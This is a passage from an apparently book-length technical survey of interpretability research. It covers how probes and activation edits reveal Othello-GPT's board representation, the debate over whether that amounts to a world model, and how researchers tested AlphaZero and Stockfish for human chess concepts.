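The new labels, "mine" and "yours", make sense because the network has to predict moves for both players. If every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player, the legal moves stay the same, so a network that uses these labels can apply one set of computations to both sides. People watching the game see the discs as black or white, which doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

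Colour was an accurate label for the state of the game, and the network had enough information to recover it. The linear probe failed because the label divided that information differently from how the network did. A low probe score can therefore mean that the information is missing, that the probe is too simple, or that researchers framed the label badly. Nanda and colleagues call this last possibility the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In their example, a network that computes gravity has a unit equal to the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. The second description may suit the network better because the force depends on the square.

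Researchers disagreed about the representation before the better label was found. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted the nonlinear probe was computing on top of a simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on the original study, thought the representation was truly nonlinear.

### Editing by adding a vector

If "mine" is a direction in activation space, changing the owner of a disc should only require a push along it. Nanda and colleagues used

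x′ = x + αw

where w is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at the chosen square and α sets the strength. They made this addition in each layer and repeated the test on 1,000 cases.

| Average errors | No edit | Gradient edit | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler edit worked at least as well, so the original success is less likely to have depended on the gradient method forcing the activations into an unnatural state. Removing a disc was also a new test, because an occupied square never becomes empty again in a real game.

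Neither edit could have shown which label is right. Within a single position, the player to move is fixed, so changing a white disc to black also switches it between "mine" and "yours". Researchers can distinguish the two labels only by comparing positions with different players to move. Across those positions, the "mine" direction keeps its meaning, while a direction for "black" would have to reverse after every turn. An intervention can therefore confirm that the network uses some information without showing which of two equivalent descriptions is better.

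Baldwin edited the network's activations to change whose turn they indicated. In one game, after an edit in the first layer, the network gave high probability to nearly all of the other player's legal moves, but also to two illegal ones. Probes on the later layers showed that the network had rebuilt its representation of the board to match the new turn, with some mistakes, and the two illegal moves were consistent with those mistakes.

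Baldwin also found that editing one square can change others. In one test position, turning the disc on A1 from white to black should not have affected the legal moves. But the edit also turned B2 black in later layers, and the network gave low probability to a move that was still legal. Adding αw(A1) changes the probe's score for B2 by α times w(A1) · w(B2), so the score is unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles. The network itself may represent the two squares in overlapping directions. Or the probe may have learned that discs on A1 and B2 often have the same owner and included a little of B2 in its direction for A1.

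Baldwin's most drastic edit replaced the whole board. He used the probe's weights in reverse to calculate 512 activations for a position from a different game, then overwrote everything the network had computed at the latest move. This could have destroyed any information that the board labels did not cover. In about 28,000 tests, the replacement worked best after layers 4 and 5. In one example, with the edit after layer 4, the output was imperfect but clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. The labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" therefore seem to capture most of the information about the position that the middle layers pass on for predicting legal moves.

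The edits do not work everywhere that the probes do. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers hardly affected the predicted move, although the probes were near their most accurate there. In a one-layer network, they could read the board, but editing it did not change the move.

### How much of the score comes from flips

A probe can get many squares right without any information about flipping, because the list of moves is enough to determine which squares are occupied and who placed each disc. Garg reanalysed the published network against three baselines. The first uses only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether a player placed a disc on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The third adds whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago, which corresponds to the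 board as it would stand if no disc were ever flipped.

In the opening above, the board without flips has the wrong colour on three of the eight discs: D4, D5 and F5. Across Garg's test positions, the third baseline gets about 64 percent of occupied squares right. Its accuracy across all squares is higher, at 80 percent, because empty squares are easy to classify.

The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. The linear probe for colour scored 0.745, and the nonlinear probe for colour scored 0.892. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.986. The table shows the share of the headroom each probe recovered.

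| Simple inputs | Floor (colour) | Linear, colour | Nonlinear, colour | Floor (mine/yours) | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Plus recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Measured against the first floor, the linear colour probe seems to recover a third of the headroom. Measured against the third, which ignores every flip, its score is negative. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" still recovers 92 percent of the headroom there, so its accuracy depends on information about flips that the network has computed. A floor that predicted some of the flips would lower the 92 percent figure, but Garg did not test one.

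Garg describes the scores, including the 45 percent for the nonlinear colour probe, as lower bounds, and trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than the original researchers used. Li's best nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7 percent of squares. On Garg's scale, that would be roughly (0.983 − 0.80) / 0.20, or 91 percent of the headroom, though the two studies used different test positions. The gap between 45 and 91 percent is probably due more to the probes than to the network. Both were trained on the same published network, but a colour probe has to learn how to combine ownership with the turn, which takes more examples than reading ownership directly.

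A nonlinear probe can therefore succeed partly through its own computation, even when it passes the control on an untrained network. The edits confirmed that Li's probes had found something real in the model, but the probes themselves converted "mine" to "black". The linear result removes most of the doubt about how much the probe contributes.

### Squares and owners as separate parts

Even the successful linear probe treats the board as a list of unrelated facts. It has a separate direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, or 192 in all, so nothing in its design connects "mine on D4" with "mine on D5". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that separates the square from its state. It learns a short vector r for each square and another, f, for each state, and turns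 the network's activations into a table of numbers B. The score for state c on square s is

rₛᵀ B f꜀

so every square shares the same three vectors for "mine", "yours" and "empty".

This probe also reached 99 percent accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of the linear probe's 98,304. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to the same size by a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85 percent. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, and its parameters could nearly reproduce the linear probe's 192 directions.

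The vectors for the squares also partly reproduced the layout of the board. About 60 percent of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. For a probe trained on the same boards encoded as random vectors, it explained 24 percent. Some of the layout therefore comes from the probe and the typical positions in Othello, but the network's activations contribute more. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself represents squares and owners separately or combines them by this multiplication.

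## Othello-GPT: how the board is computed and how far it is used

Editing Othello-GPT's activations changes which moves it predicts, so its later layers use the board. The edits don't show how the earlier layers compute the board, or whether the network would use it for anything besides predicting legal moves.

*MetaOthello* splits the game into two rules. The update rule takes a board and a move and gives the next board, with the trapped discs flipped. The validation rule takes a board and gives the legal moves. An ordinary program stores one board and applies the two rules to it in turn. If Othello-GPT worked this way, "the model has a board" would describe its computation. Otherwise, the phrase may only summarise what a probe can read.

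Eight layers are too few to do this for a whole game. The network also can't simply update its previous board, because that board is largely complete only by layer 5 (of layers 0 to 7). At the next move, only layers 6 and 7 could use it, which leaves almost no room to build the new board from it. The network therefore has to compute each board from the list of moves and from partial results.

### A bag of heuristics

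In a 2024 forum post, four researchers proposed that the network computes the board with a "bag of heuristics", many rules that each concern a few squares and are often but not always right. One unit in layer 1 roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". "Yours" means the player who has just moved, because it is now the other player's turn.

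Suppose black plays A4 in two different games. The table shows part of the fourth row.

| | A4 | B4 | C4 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, before | empty | white | white | black |
| Game 1, after | black (yours) | black (yours) | black (yours) | black (yours) |
| Game 2, before | empty | white | white | white |
| Game 2, after | black (yours) | white (mine) | white (mine) | white (mine) |
| The rule's answer in both games | – | yours | yours | yours |

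In game 1, the new disc traps B4 and C4 against D4, and the rule is right about all three squares. In game 2, the white discs continue through E4 and F4 is empty, so no black disc closes the line. A4 is legal only because it traps a disc along a diagonal. Nothing flips in this row, and the rule is wrong about all three squares. When this unit fires by mistake, the network takes longer to find the right owners, but other units correct the error in later layers. The researchers also saw the probe's reading of a square rise and fall repeatedly across layers 0 to 4, as expected if many fallible rules were adding up.

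The rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so the same trap one row down needs other units. The network seems to compute legal moves similarly. A total of 1,036 lines of squares can make a move legal, each running from an empty square over one or more of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. For about 75 percent of these lines, the researchers found a unit in layers 4 to 6 that fired almost exactly when that line, or another line allowing the same move, was present. Switching such units off in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move by only 1.5 percent on average, so no single group of units accounts for most of the prediction.

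The post did not rule out a short general algorithm running alongside the local rules. One reader added that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks, and would look like a bag of unrelated rules if a machine ran them all at once. Finding many local units is therefore weak evidence against a general rule. The A4 unit is better evidence because it isn't just the general rule applied in one place. A correct check would depend on who owns the discs on B4, C4 and D4.

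### How many units follow simple rules

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically. Two of them had also worked on the forum post. They used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree to each unit. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here, each series had at most four questions, which could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. A path through a tree can be read as a rule, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is yours and the one after that is mine", which is a condition for a legal move.

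In layer 5, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 units with an R² above 0.7. The other 55 percent may follow rules that need more than four questions, or take part in computations spread over many units. Singh and colleagues mention a 2025 study that found circuits their trees could not describe, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next.

To test the trees, they replaced the well-predicted units in whole layers with the trees' outputs. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they set the same units to zero or to their average activation instead, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6.

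Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether units do the specific job their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the units whose trees responded to one line, then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other did.

| After switching the units off | Targeted line | Other line |
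|---|---|---|
| Average fall in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Move keeps less than 10% of its probability | 28.7% of cases | 9.4% |
| Move keeps less than 1% of its probability | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
| All top predictions still legal | 99.4% of cases | 99.7% |

The units matter more for the line they supposedly detect than for other lines, but how much more depends on the measure. The average fall in the move's probability is less than twice as large, while the strictest measure shows a fourfold difference, or tenfold without the 12 playable squares nearest the centre. In about 70 percent of cases, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways of recognising it as legal.

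Singh and colleagues also trained a linear probe on layer 5, where it was 99.4 percent accurate, then deleted the directions it used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33 percent accurate, no better than guessing among the three labels. Layer 5 therefore seems to contain only one linearly readable copy of the board. Many separate rules contribute to this copy, and later units use it to find legal moves. The phrase "the model has a board" accurately describes this intermediate result, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the network flips discs by one general procedure.

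### Testing what carries over to new tasks

A network that relies on the board when it predicts moves might not rely on it when it learns something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a method they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data leave several open. Despite the name, the method does not read activations. It works as follows:

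1. Train a network to predict the next move in Othello games.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. For each dataset, toss a coin for every board, and give every sequence of moves that leads to that board the resulting output, 0 or 1.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset, which is known as fine-tuning.
4. Collect the copies' predictions for other sequences of moves.
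5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences that lead to the same board, and for pairs that lead to different boards.

For example, the openings F5, F6, E6 and E6, F6, F5 lead to the same board. If a copy generalises by board, it should give the same output for both, even if neither was in its dataset. The output can't be right or wrong, because the coin could have landed either way.

The method yields two scores. Let m(x) be a copy's output for sequence x. Before rescaling, they are

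R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)), when x and x′ lead to the same board

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), when they lead to different boards

R-IB measures how consistently the copies answer when the board is the same, and D-IB measures how well they distinguish between different boards. Vafa and colleagues rescaled both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A copy that always gives the same answer would get a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, so a network needs to do well on both. If chance agreement is one half and the rescaling is linear, an R-IB of 0.70 means that the copies gave matching answers for about 85 percent of pairs with the same board.

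They tested a transformer and four networks of other designs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks that had never seen an Othello game.

| Network | Top move legal | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on Othello | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
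| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello made four of the five networks more consistent across move sequences that lead to the same board, but it didn't make the transformer more consistent. It also made all five worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues conclude that networks that almost always play legal moves don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks.

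The scores depend on the set-up. With 10 examples per dataset instead of 100, the transformer's R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB 0.36. With 500 examples, they were 0.58 and 0.85. No setting brought both close to 1. The test also used only openings of up to ten moves, all drawn from the same ten moves in different orders. A network could also represent the board and still have a low D-IB. If it has a separate direction for each square, a simple rule fitted to those directions will tend to give similar outputs for boards that differ by one disc, whereas the labels assigned to those boards by coin toss are unrelated. This objection applies less to R-IB, because a rule that used only the board would give identical outputs for identical boards.

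The networks also did better on less artificial tasks, such as when Vafa and colleagues trained them to answer whether black or white has more discs. The transformer that had learned Othello was 95.6 percent accurate on this question, and the untrained one was 75.4 percent accurate. Learning to predict moves evidently helped the network answer questions about the board, even though it didn't generalise by board from 100 random examples.

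### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. Two boards can differ in several discs and still allow the same moves, so a network trained only to predict the next move doesn't need to distinguish such boards. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong, but the legal moves on the predicted board frequently matched those on the real one.

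They then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and for pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on the first and 0.63 on the second, and the other four networks showed the same pattern. The networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves more alike, but not as identical, which would give a score of 0. Boards with the same legal moves may also share more discs, which could explain some of the gap.

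Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a related pattern in a transformer they trained on random Othello games. Linear probes were more accurate for squares that affected the next legal moves than for other squares, and the gap grew in deeper layers. But the probes still decoded the irrelevant squares better than chance, which raises the question of why the network learned to represent them.

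Rofin and colleagues traced this to three ways in which prediction errors change the weights. An error on the next move directly improves the computations that would have helped predict it. An error on a later move can improve computations at earlier positions, because later positions use their activations. And because the network uses the same weights at every move, a computation that is useful at one point in the game also runs at points where it isn't. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, but the other two were positive. Training therefore still favors representing these squares, though less strongly, since they may affect later moves.

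This may explain why the network scores poorly on the new tasks even though the probes are accurate. In the published Othello-GPT, linear probes read more than 99 percent of squares correctly, so any gap in accuracy between relevant and irrelevant squares must be small. Information about irrelevant squares can be present and still have less influence on what the network learns next.

### From one move to the next

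Most of this evidence concerns single positions. In November 2026, Cao and colleagues examined how the activations change between moves. In each of 1,000 positions, they compared a legal move that flips exactly one disc with another legal move that leaves that disc alone. The difference between the probe's "mine" and "yours" logits for that disc changed by 14 from one move to the other, enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 for one owner into 1,000 to 1 for the other. The stored board therefore changes as the update rule requires, although this doesn't show how the network computes the change.

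They also took randomly generated legal games and replaced single moves with illegal ones of three kinds: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no opposing discs, and moves legal only for the opponent. A linear probe on layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 percent accuracy. Another probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of the three kinds of violation, was right 78 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

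A second detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations z travel from one move to the next,

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖

and looks for points where these steps become shorter than is usual at that stage of a game. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher on this detector than a randomly chosen legal one 68 percent of the time, where chance would be 50. The figure was 76 percent for moves that trap nothing and 60 percent for moves onto occupied squares. Measuring the steps between the features of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to 75 percent.

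A move that traps nothing flips no discs, so the stored board may change less than usual. The activations would then travel a shorter distance even without any check for legality, so the shorter distance alone doesn't show that the network detects illegal moves. Cao and colleagues report a correlation and leave causal tests to future work. They also had the network play 1,000 games against itself, sampling moves from its own probabilities, and 885 were legal throughout.

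### Facts and words in the dispute over "world model"

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, by three of the researchers behind the original Othello-GPT study, says a network contains a world model if it meets three conditions. A simple function, such as a linear probe, can turn the network's activations into a simplified description of the world. No equally simple function can get that description from the network's input or output, and the description helps determine what the network does. Othello-GPT fits this definition well because the list of moves doesn't show the flips, different boards can have the same legal moves, and editing the board represented in its activations changes its predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Othello-GPT's legal play, readable board and successful edits as three levels of evidence for a world model.

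This definition covers only the current state of the world, and the effects of actions are left for later work. It also doesn't depend on how well a network performs, since a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say that program has a model of the game. Evidence that a network uses a bag of heuristics doesn't rule out a world model, because the definition allows the model to explain only part of the network's behaviour.

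Vafa and colleagues hold that a world model should shape what a network infers from a small amount of new data. Their main example is a transformer that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. They also argue that several descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, in which case a probe cannot show which one the network uses. Editing the activations can show this for the task the network was trained on, but not for new tasks.

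The two sides can therefore accept nearly all of each other's results. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, explains why with an example. Two systems have the same map and find routes the same way, but only one can draw a new map from reports about another place. No number of correct answers about the first map would show which system can do this. Wu accepts that the edits show that the network represents the board and that this representation plays a role in predicting moves, but argues that they leave open whether the trained network could learn the rules of another game. By the same reasoning, a failure to learn something new would not undo the evidence from the edits.

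In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that deep learning systems often have real but "fractured" understanding, made up of pieces that are reliable locally but seldom unified into a few general principles. The A4 unit fits this description well.

Some disagreement about facts remains. The successful edits used the published eight-layer network, while Vafa and colleagues trained their own networks, including a 12-layer transformer. Running both tests on the same network would show whether a board that passes the editing test can still fail to guide new learning. The training games may matter too. Cao and colleagues describe an earlier study by Vafa's group in which a network trained on championship games sometimes accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers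 replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it made illegal moves in most games. The network trained on random games did not have these problems, so the case for a board model is stronger for it than for Othello networks in general.

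## AlphaZero in chess: testing for human concepts written as formulas

The rules of Othello determine who owns the disc on D4, so researchers could check every label they looked for in Othello-GPT. Chess players also use words for judgements, such as "king safety", and no rule defines how safe a king is. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (preprint 2021, journal article 2022), McGrath and colleagues turned such words into formulas and looked for the formulas' values in AlphaZero's activations.

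AlphaZero is a demanding test because it learned chess only from games against itself, running 800 search simulations before each move. Researchers had already found human-like concepts in networks that process photographs or language, but those networks had learned from material that people produced, and some had learned categories that people chose. If AlphaZero's activations match players' concepts, the match did not come from training on human games.

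People still supplied the rules and the format of the input, which has a separate plane for each type of piece and each player. A probe that finds bishops would therefore show very little about what the network learned. AlphaZero also receives the board from the perspective of the player to move, so its designers built in the distinction between "mine" and "yours" that researchers at first overlooked in Othello-GPT.

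### Chess terms as formulas

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that gives a number for each position. For "has the bishop pair", the function is

c(position) = 1 if the player to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" uses 93 functions from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a handwritten evaluation function, and 116 new ones written for the study. Some of the new functions check whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, or whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn. Another adds up a player's material, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

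Stockfish's functions involve more judgement. Its king safety score depends on the number and types of pieces attacking the squares around the king, how well the king is sheltered, and how many pawns are nearby. Stockfish also applies a penalty if the king's side of the board has no pawns. It subtracts one player's score from the other's and blends a middlegame version with an endgame version, and the study uses the resulting number as its measure of "king safety".

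### The probe and its controls

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and the study counts each block as one layer. Each layer outputs 256 grids of 8 by 8 activations, or 16,384 activations in total.

The labelled positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human games. For concepts with a range of values, McGrath and colleagues used 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the two answers, which left between 50,363 and 100,000 training positions. They split the data by position rather than by game. But 160,000 positions from 100,000 games is fewer than two per game on average, so near-identical positions from the same game should be rare.

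For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a separate linear probe by minimising

(1/N) Σ (w · z + b − c)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

where z is the list of activations, c is the concept's value, w and b are the probe's weights and constant, and N is the number of positions. The terms with λ penalise large weights and push most of them to zero, so the probe can use only a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns w · z + b into a probability. The score is R² for concepts with a range of values. For yes-or-no concepts it is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and 90 percent accuracy scores 0.8.

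As controls, "Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" fitted the same probes to the raw input and to the network before training. If a concept scores well on either, a probe can read it without anything the network learned. The paper also replaced the concept with random numbers, and those probes scored zero everywhere. This last control is a weak check because every test position had a new random number that no probe could predict, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. Hewitt and Liang's control task was stricter because its random tags stayed the same from training to test.

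### Scores by layer and training step

The study presents its scores in "what–when–where plots", one for each concept. Each plot shows the probe's score as height, against the training step (0 to 1 million) and the layer (0 to 20). The edges at layer 0 and step 0 show the two controls, the raw input and the untrained network.

In many of the plots, scores stay low in every layer until about step 32,000. After that, they rise steeply over the early layers and level off by about layer 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute something that the tested concepts don't describe.

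The text of the study gives few exact scores, but it describes concepts that behave quite differently:

| Concept | Raw input | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | low | R² above 0.75 by layer 10 |
| Opponent threatens mate in one | low | high, and rising through all the layers |
| Stockfish's threats score | low | fairly low even at its early peak, then a sharp drop |
| One player's material | high | high in every layer, even before training |
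| Difference in material | low | predictable, and more so in later layers |
| Pawns on the same colour squares as the player's bishop | low | low even at its best layer |

The mate threat is the best evidence of learned computation. Detecting it requires working out what the opponent could do next, and the probe reads the answer from the network without any search. By contrast, the score for one player's material is just as high before training, so it provides no evidence about what AlphaZero learned.

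The threats score is harder to interpret because it combines which threats exist with the weight Stockfish gives each one. Probes for specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, did well. The network may therefore detect threats but weight them differently from Stockfish, or spread the information over more activations than a probe can use under the penalty. The drop in later layers could mean that the network uses the information and then discards it, or that the information takes a form that a linear probe can't read, as disc colour did in Othello-GPT.

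Many threat concepts rise gradually across the layers because each convolution combines only neighbouring squares, so information about a bishop at the far end of a diagonal takes several layers to arrive. McGrath and colleagues found signs of this with non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that Hilton's team used on CoinRun. One factor in the first layer responded to diagonal moves of up to three squares, and longer moves appeared only in later layers. McGrath's team extracted 36 factors per layer but could not explain most of those in the later layers.

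### Positions on which the probe failed

McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05 percent of errors made by the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was more favourable to white than Stockfish's score was, and black's queen could be captured in all 12.

If black has just taken white's queen and white is about to take black's, Stockfish's evaluation function counts white as a queen down. This doesn't hurt Stockfish's play, because its search follows a series of captures to the end before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to account for the recapture. On this account, the probe failed because AlphaZero's activations reflect a better estimate than the formula gives.

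A more ordinary explanation is that penalised probes underestimate extreme values, and that in human games a player who is a queen down is often in the middle of an exchange. The study offers some evidence against this. In its plots of the activations, positions with extreme scores formed clusters, many of which contained none of the large errors. A direct test would compare positions where the queen can be recaptured with positions that have equally extreme scores but where it cannot.

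### When the concepts appear

Because the formulas and test positions stayed the same, any change in a score during training comes from the network. Scores for many concepts begin to rise at around step 32,000, about when the network's choice of opening moves changes. For the first 25,000 steps, the network gives roughly equal probability to all 20 first moves. It then adopts 1 e4, one of the most popular human first moves, within about 10,000 steps. These timings depend on the training settings, such as how often self-play switches to the newest version of the network.

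Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, compared games between versions from different training steps before he saw the other results. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had only a crude grasp of material, and that the version from step 32,000 had largely mastered it. In his view, the main improvement between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety. His judgement is useful because it doesn't depend on any probe.

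A second training run from different random weights produced similar plots for the concepts, but move choices varied much more between runs. In the Ruy Lopez (1 e4 e5 2 Nf3 Nc6 3 Bb5), players consider 3...Nf6 and 3...a6 about equally good. Two of four training runs gave 3...Nf6 final probabilities of 93 and 89 percent. The other two gave it 6 and 8 percent, with most of the probability on 3...a6. Similar probe scores therefore don't imply similar play, even in a position that must have come up very often in every run.

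Outside researchers can't repeat these tests on AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, used networks of nearly the same design from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. They probed 12 versions from different stages of training for eight concepts and a random control, and reported a "striking similarity" to the original plots. This similarity makes it less likely that the results were specific to DeepMind's training runs. It doesn't address weaknesses in the method, because both studies used the same probes.

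One such weakness is the choice of positions, because a probe trained and tested on human games may rely on patterns that are common only in those games. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) applied the same kind of probe to smaller versions of chess, which have no archive of human games. It took its positions from games between networks at many stages of training and added random moves for variety. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed a transformer that plays at grandmaster level in ordinary chess but struggles in Chess960, where the pieces start in a shuffled order.

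### Predicting the value from human concepts

The probes show what someone can read from the activations, not how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position. To study that relation, McGrath and colleagues predicted the network's value output from the formulas:

v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here c is a list of concept values, and tanh keeps the weighted total between −1 and 1, the same range as the value itself. The researchers fitted new weights for each stage of training. If material had a weight of 0.6, for example, a player with a typical material advantage and no other advantage would get a predicted value of tanh(0.6), or about 0.54.

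They began with only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights relative to a pawn were close to the values beginners learn. Nobody gave AlphaZero these values, so this is good evidence that they reflect the game and not just human convention.

They then used six of Stockfish's terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Imbalance compares combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight, and space counts safe squares in the centre. The weights on material and space were distinguishable from zero by step 2,000. Those on king safety, threats and mobility became distinguishable from zero only after step 8,000 and grew substantially from step 32,000. Imbalance ended with almost no weight. This fits the probe results, because a probe could recover imbalance from early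 layers but not from the last one.

The earlier preprint dated the first use of material to step 16,000 and found that space emerged late. Material comes before king safety and mobility in both versions, but the timing of space depends on the details of the analysis.

Neither version states in its main text how much of the variation in AlphaZero's value the six terms leave unexplained. This is a serious gap because the weights come from the best available formula, which may still predict badly. The results support an order of importance among the six terms, but don't show that the terms account for most of AlphaZero's judgement.

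The regression also doesn't use the activations. A probe can recover king safety from layer 10, and king safety can help predict the value, even if the value head doesn't use the information the probe recovered, because the layer's activations and the value both depend on the same board.

### How much the probe scores support

The position fully determines the value of each concept, except for some concepts that record whether a particular capture came next in the human game. The ceiling is therefore 1, and the floor matters a great deal. For example, the difference in material is a weighted sum of the input, with +9 for each of the player's queens, −9 for each of the opponent's, and so on for the other pieces. A linear probe without a penalty could compute it perfectly from the raw input, which would leave no headroom.

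The penalty keeps the input score low. The exact weights, one for each type of piece on each square, have a total size of about 2,700. With the smallest λ in the study, 0.003, they would add about 8 to the quantity the probe minimises, assuming the concept was measured in pawns. Always guessing the average would give a lower value unless the standard deviation of the difference was nearly three pawns. One player's material varies far more, falling from 39 points to a handful over a long game, so the same penalty hardly affects its score. A trained layer can store the difference in a few large activations, which a probe can read with small weights. The rise in the score therefore shows that the network encodes the difference compactly, as McGrath and colleagues also conclude, not that it computed something difficult.

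A stronger baseline would also shrink the result for Stockfish's total score. In a later version of Stockfish, material accounts for about 57 percent of the variation in the handwritten evaluation. If a predictor that used only material reached 0.57 on AlphaZero's test positions, a probe score of 0.75 would give

U = (0.75 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.42

This comparison is rough because the program version and the positions differ, but it suggests that much of the 0.75 could come from counting pieces.

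The penalty can also make a score too low. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on the square of any queen that can be captured. A penalised probe might put weight only on the squares where queens are captured most often, and miss captures that the network detected elsewhere.

A probe may also score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Stockfish's programmers chose its terms because they help predict who will win, which AlphaZero's network also learned to predict. Part of a king safety probe's score could therefore come from a general estimate of winning chances. Predicting each concept from the value output alone would give a suitable baseline.

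McGrath and colleagues describe their method as correlational and did not edit the activations. They note that chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. If a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so the label "in check" changes too. Editing the activations avoids this problem but may produce a state that never occurs in play. Researchers managed such edits in Othello-GPT, and a parallel study of the game Hex tested whether its network used the concepts, but the evidence for AlphaZero in chess covers only what a probe can read.

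### The same formulas in Stockfish's own network

Since version 12, Stockfish has been able to evaluate positions with a small neural network instead of its handwritten function. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) compared the two in version 14.1 on 100,000 positions. This comparison tests the formulas directly, because the same program can use either evaluation and plays much better with the network.

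A weighted sum of the handwritten terms explained less than 50 percent of the variation in the network's evaluations. Pálsson and Björnsson also calculated each term's Shapley value, the average amount the term adds to R² over all the orders in which the terms could enter the sum.

| Term | Network | Handwritten function |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (how easily an advantage can be converted) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
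| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |

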